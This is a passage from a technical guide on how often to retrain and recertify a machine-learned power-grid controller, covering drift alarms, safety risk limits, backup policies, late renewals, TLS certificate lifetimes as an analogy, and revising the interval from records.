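Investigating an alarm before paying for a renewal saves money. Sadeghian and colleagues tested such a rule, which retrains the model only if a detector has found a change, enough correct answers are available for training, and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise it alerts the staff and keeps the old model. Keeping the old model matters when a sensor is broken, because a new one would learn from the faulty data.

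Their rule retrained before the true change between an eighth and a third as often as a plain detector, but it had a lower net benefit on most of the streams with artificial changes. Every new model had to pass a trial on live data, but when retraining was cheap, removing the trial increased the net benefit on 11 of the 13 streams. Investigations of alarms should therefore be quick. On the grid, each day of delay after a real change costs £10,000, so a one-day check is worthwhile if at least one alarm in ten is false, ignoring the cost of the check.

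### Why the safety limit stays in place

With a 60-day term, the average daily risk on the grid would be about 27 in a million, more than twice the limit of 12. A monitor would have to remove at least 61% of the risk from model error to make that term acceptable, ignoring any extra switchovers. The monitor in the example catches 75% of the staleness loss, but this doesn't show that it would remove enough of the risk, because the loss is measured in money and the changes that cost the most may not be the dangerous ones.

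For example, some solar inverters disconnect when the grid frequency drops. On ordinary days they behave like any others, so fuel costs stay normal and the monitor's tests detect no problem. The problem first appears when the frequency drops and the panels disconnect, and by then the grid may be seconds from a blackout. The monitor may have caught nine tenths of the staleness loss over the past year without reducing this risk at all.

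The operator needs evidence that the whole response to a dangerous change works before relaxing the safety limit. The monitor must detect the change before it causes a violation, the backup policy must take over in time, and the backup must be safe on the changed grid. As with switchover tests, the evidence must cover faults that affect several parts at once.

Engineers can simulate only the dangerous changes they have thought of, and this is a much bigger problem than the number of tests. If a monitor detected all of seven dangerous changes in time, this would show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 61% of such changes. But that conclusion requires the seven to be a random sample of the dangerous changes the grid will face, and nobody can draw such a sample.

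Relaxing the limit for one kind of change at a time is more realistic. Suppose a quarter of the model-error risk comes from power-line failures that the model does not reflect. Each line has two independent sensors that report a failure within a second, and engineers have proved that the backup is safe when any one line is out. If they can also show that the sensors and the changeover almost never fail, they can leave this risk out of r, which falls from 0.0000008 to 0.0000006. With no lead time, the longest permitted term then rises from 20 days to 28. A general promise that the monitor will detect unusual behaviour would not justify any increase.

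The operator doesn't need such proof to end a term early. If the monitor detects that an assumption of the certificate is false, the backup should take over immediately, whatever the date and however many renewals the operator has paid for. A debt rule like the one in *RCCDA* must not delay this. The backup costs £2,000 an hour, or £48,000 a day, so it makes sense to keep alarms about false assumptions separate from those that only report higher costs. After an alarm about costs alone, the old controller can stay in service while engineers investigate.

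Too many triggered renewals can also push the risk over the safety limit, because each switchover adds 40 in a million. If renewals are less than four days apart on average, the base risk plus the risk from switchovers exceeds 12 in a million a day, even with a perfect world model. The operator should set a minimum time between renewals that only save money, and find out why the alarms are so frequent before it replaces the controller again.

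## Plan for late renewals and revise the interval

If a certificate expires before its replacement is ready, the operator can stop the controller, run the backup policy, or extend the old controller's approval. Each choice is safe only under certain conditions, which the operator should check well before the expiry date.

There appear to be no records of late renewals of verified controllers. The closest evidence comes from web security, American power grids and research on backup policies. The figures in the grid example, however, are invented.

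### Stop, fall back or extend

| Choice | When it is safe | Main drawback on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system comes to rest in a safe state | A grid has no such state |
| Run the backup policy | Its own certificate is valid and covers the current state | It costs £48,000 a day |
| Extend the old controller | Its certificate passes a check against the current world model | The check may fail on the last day |

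A delivery robot can stop in an empty corridor, but if the grid controller stops, the batteries and standby generators get no signal to supply power. Even a fairly small gap between supply and demand is dangerous. SunStar's *Visayas grid placed on Red Alert* (2026) reports a warning of possible power cuts on a Philippine grid because its capacity was 7% below the expected peak. A stopped controller could cause a similar gap even when plenty of generators are available. Stopping is therefore an option only if trained staff or an older automatic system can take over at once.

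The backup policy also works only from some states. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup can reach a safe equilibrium from it. For example, a robot whose backup policy is to brake can avoid a wall only if it starts braking far enough away. Their program simulates the backup before each action and rejects any action that would lead to an unrecoverable state. Similarly, the old grid controller must end its term with enough battery charge for both the backup and the next controller.

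A backup can do more than stop the system. Banerjee and colleagues added a planner that looks for the most useful action among those that keep the system recoverable. On 13 simulated tasks, the safety mechanism intervened 76% less often than under the ordinary method, and rewards were 29% higher. The guarantee assumes that the model predicts each next state exactly, which no grid model does.

The backup's certificate also depends on a world model, so it needs an expiry date too. Its wider ranges should make it last longer than the main controller's. The operator should renew the two on different dates, so that one delay can't leave the grid without a certified controller.

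To extend the old controller's use, engineers first need a current world model. They will often have one, because updating the model is the first step of the late renewal. They test the old certificate on the new model and confirm that the grid's present state meets the certificate's starting condition. If the certificate covers only a fixed period, they must also extend the proof to cover the extra days. A controller that passes has in effect been renewed without a switchover, which avoids the switchover risk of 40 in a million.

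An extension without a new model only prolongs the use of old data. Extending a 20-day term by two days raises the average daily risk from 12 to 12.6 in a million, which is over the limit. Extending a 15-day term by two days raises it from 10.7 to 11.2, which is within the limit. An operator who wants to allow such extensions must therefore plan shorter terms from the start.

### What late renewals cost

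Suppose one renewal in ten is late, by two days on average. Each renewal then leads to an average of 0.2 days under the backup policy. The backup runs 0.2/20 = 1% of the time with a 20-day interval and 4% with a 5-day interval.

Lateness costs £48,000 a day and adds £9,600 to the cost of the average renewal. This raises the renewal cost, K, from £90,000 to £99,600 but lengthens the lowest-cost interval only from 30 to 32 days. A single late renewal can cost far more than the average suggests. If it is two days late, the backup time costs £96,000, which is more than an entire renewal normally costs.

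### Choose a starting date

Starting earlier makes a late renewal less likely, but if the new controller is ready early and has to wait, its data go out of date. In a 20-day term, each extra day of waiting costs 20 × £200 = £4,000. Each day of lateness costs £48,000. The cheapest starting date is roughly the one at which the chance of being late is

4,000/(4,000 + 48,000) = 7.7%

Suppose the operator has records of 20 renewals. Four took 6 days, seven took 7, four took 8, three took 9, one took 11 and one took 13. The table applies these lead times to different starting dates.

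| Start before expiry | Share late | Backup cost per renewal | Cost of older data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 45% | £48,000 | £32,000 | £80,000 |
| 9 days | 10% | £14,400 | £37,200 | £51,600 |
| 10 days | 10% | £9,600 | £40,800 | £50,400 |
| 11 days | 5% | £4,800 | £44,400 | £49,200 |
| 13 days | 0% | £0 | £52,000 | £52,000 |

Starting at the typical lead time of 7 days is by far the worst choice. On cost alone, 11 days is the best.

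The safety limit may not allow it. With the original model-error risk rate, r, no interval is safe if the lead time is more than 2.5 days. We therefore assume that the engineers have halved r by widening the ranges in the world model. A 20-day term then meets the limit only if the data are at most 10 days old when the controller enters service. The operator should start 10 days ahead, which costs £1,200 more per renewal than starting 11 days ahead.

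The two slowest renewals would still miss the date, and their data would be too old for a term of any length. Before either controller enters service, the engineers would have to update its model with newer measurements and check the certificate again.

Twenty records also provide little information about the worst delays. If future renewals resemble past ones, the chance that the next one takes longer than all 20 is up to 1 in 21. The backup's certificate should therefore last well beyond the longest delay so far. Renewals that change the model's structure need separate records and an earlier start.

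### How web security shortened its intervals

A web security certificate, or TLS certificate, lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real holder of a domain name. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime. Its first rules allowed 60 months. In April 2025, its members approved a three-phase schedule that ends at 47 days, and its *Latest Baseline Requirements* confirms the dates. The first phase took effect in March 2026, and *47-Day TLS Certificates* (Hicks, 2026) still listed the same phases that November.

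| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check at issue | Oldest possible check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, just as a world model's age at expiry is the lead time plus the term, L + T. The forum is cutting the lifetime by a factor of about 8 and the age of the oldest check by a factor of 14.

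CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives staleness as the first reason for shorter certificate lifetimes. A certificate is correct when issued, but domains change hands and the facts in it become less reliable. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates that issuers should never have granted, and make it easier to replace weak cryptography. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but only after somebody notices the problem, and the browser must then learn of the revocation. An expiry date works even if neither happens. The same argument favours keeping a latest renewal date for a grid controller even if it has a monitor.

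The forum spread the change over several years so that members could alter the timing if problems emerged. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers voted for the change, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against.

Participants had disagreed more during the debate that Wilson (2025) opened with *Discussion Period Begins*. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek issuer, supported 100 days but opposed 47. He expected higher costs, overloaded public certificate logs and trouble for organisations with old systems. He pointed out that passports last for years although people sometimes change their names, and asked what share of domains change owners each year, which is the staleness rate in the renewal formula. Wendy Brown, another participant, said that nobody had explained what security 45-day certificates add over 90- or 100-day ones. She also noted that many organisations regularly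 have periods when they avoid all changes, and that longer lifetimes make it easier to schedule renewals around them.

Aaron Gable replied that automation removes most of the burden, since an automated client can obtain a replacement in seconds. He had no strong opinion on whether the limit should be 47 or 100 days, but he wanted domain checks to expire sooner. If a check stays valid for as long as a certificate does, an attacker who briefly controls a site can request a new certificate on the check's last day and impersonate the site for twice as long as people expect. HARICA eventually voted for the ballot. The ballot includes no estimate of the burden of a renewal or of how often certificates go out of date, so it isn't evidence that 47 days is the best interval.

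### Outages and the limits of automation

Automated renewal generally uses ACME, a protocol for requesting and installing certificates. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* recommends it to anyone renewing by hand, because it reduces human error and prevents missed expiry dates. But ACME can only renew the certificates it has been set up for. iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage* (2026) describes an expired certificate that took down a service for tracking the Australian Senate's business. The certificate came from an unapproved provider and was in a former employee's name, and the department had no record of it. Staff had to find the cause and prove that they owned the certificate before they could replace it.

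Some other reports are less certain. When Microsoft 365 failed for some customers in August 2026, *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) attributed the failure to an expired certificate, but this was an inference from error messages. Microsoft had confirmed only the outage.

Renewals can also become necessary without warning. In October 2026, the issuer GoDaddy revoked more than 400,000 certificates. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, attributes this to an error in GoDaddy's documentation. According to a customer's notice in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), the certificates had not been compromised, but the customer still had to prepare a new one. A bug in a proof checker could similarly invalidate every controller certificate it had approved, so it would be safer to have a different program check the backup's certificate.

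The renewal system may also fail. In Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026), the company asked customers to stop redeploying certificates while it investigated a fault. Certificates already in use kept working, so a customer could wait if its certificate had two weeks left, but not if it expired that afternoon.

The most important difference from controllers is that renewing a web certificate requires no new safety proof. The issuer confirms who controls the domain, and the website behaves as before. A controller renewal may change the model, the policy and the assumptions that people have to review. A missed web renewal also usually leads to a browser warning or an unavailable service, whereas a grid without a controller may black out. The 47-day limit therefore doesn't indicate how often an operator should renew a controller, and ACME renewals that take seconds don't show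 that controller renewals can be as quick.

### Pressure to postpone

Power companies have to postpone safety work when electricity is scarce. In October 2026, PJM, the largest American grid operator, issued a maximum generation alert because it expected warm weather and planned maintenance to make supply tight. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Issues Maximum Generation Alert for Oct. 13* (2026) explains that under such an alert, the owners of power plants and lines decide which maintenance or testing they can defer or cancel. PJM also recalled equipment from maintenance. Postponing the work may well have been the safer choice that week, and nothing suggests it caused an accident.

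A late renewal would be especially awkward at such a time because the backup policy relies on keeping extra generators running. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, a federal order let PJM use customers' backup generation as a last resort before declaring the highest level of emergency. With so little in reserve, there might not be enough generators for the backup policy, and an extension would be very tempting. The operator should schedule expiry dates outside seasons when shortages are likely.

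Repeated extensions can exceed the risk limit even when each one looks safer than switching controllers. In the original grid example, with data that are new at the start, extending a 20-day term by two days adds a risk of 38 in a million. Switching to a new controller and running it for the same two days adds 46, mostly from the switchover. The next two extensions add 41 and 44, both still below 46. After all three, the term has lasted 26 days and its average daily risk is 13.9 in a million, above the limit of 12. The two-day comparison is misleading because a new controller's lower risk lasts far longer than two days.

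Limiting the length of each extension achieves little if the number of extensions is unlimited. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* describes emergency orders that can keep American power plants running. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Department of Energy can renew it any number of times. The department issued 21 emergency orders of all kinds between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the following two years. Orders have required seven plants to stay available past their planned retirement dates, although a court recently struck down one of the orders. A change of policy explains much of the increase, so this example is a legal analogy and doesn't measure how safety limits erode.

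The operator should decide in advance how long an extension may last and allow only one per term. An extension should require a successful check against the current model and approval from someone who isn't responsible for delivering the renewal on time. If that person doesn't approve the extension, the backup should take over automatically.

Reviewers can also become less careful as reviews turn into a routine. They approve about 18 controllers a year at a 20-day interval and 73 at a 5-day interval. A long series of approvals could mean that the models are good or that nobody reads them closely any more. Engineers can find out by adding deliberate mistakes to some of the models under review and removing the mistakes before deployment. If reviewers catch all 20 of 20 mistakes, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but if they miss five, the operator knows there is a problem.

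### Revise the interval

The first interval rests on rehearsals and estimates. Each renewal adds evidence, provided that the operator records it in a usable form.

| Record at each renewal | What it updates |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, working hours and switchover losses | Renewal cost, K |
| The controller's extra losses at each age of the model | Staleness cost rate, a |
| Assumptions that failed, and the model's age at the time | Model-error risk rate, r |
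| Faults at the switchover, including harmless ones | Switchover risk, q |
| Start and finish dates, and days under the backup | Lead time, L, and the starting date |

A yearly revision is probably often enough for costs, since a 20-day interval provides about 18 records a year. If better review tools have cut K to £50,000 and a now appears to be £400, the lowest-cost interval is about 16 days. Moving from 20 days to 16 would save £175 a day, or about £64,000 a year. If new staffing plans and contracts cost £30,000, the savings would cover that in about six months.

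The operator should repeat the calculation across the plausible range of a. If a is really only £250, a 16-day interval costs £125 a day more than a 20-day one. A small expected gain seldom justifies a change, because the cost curve is so flat near its lowest point. A useful rule is to change the interval only if the likely saving before the next revision exceeds the cost of changing and most plausible values of a give a saving.

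The operator must act on safety problems as they arise, without waiting for the yearly revision. If new evidence raises r so that the longest safe term falls from 20 days to 14, the shorter limit must also apply to the controller already in service. If that controller is on day 16 of its term, it has already expired under the new limit, and the operator must run the backup or check the old certificate against the current model.

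Shortening the term helps only if the model's age is the problem. If q turns out to be twice as high as the operator thought, the average daily risk is at least 13.3 in a million no matter what interval it chooses. The operator should then keep the grid on the backup until engineers have made switchovers safer.

Even a few faults can be evidence that the estimated fault rate is too low. The example assumes one dangerous fault per 250 switchovers. At that rate, a year with 18 switchovers has a 7% chance of at least one dangerous fault and about a 0.2% chance of two or more. One fault is a reason to investigate, and after two the operator should no longer rely on the estimate.

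A year without faults is much weaker evidence, because it would be likely even if q were several times too high. The operator should therefore lengthen the interval only when tests or engineering arguments support lower values of q or r. It can lengthen the interval in stages, as the CA/Browser Forum did when shortening certificate lifetimes, and return to a shorter one if the records get worse.
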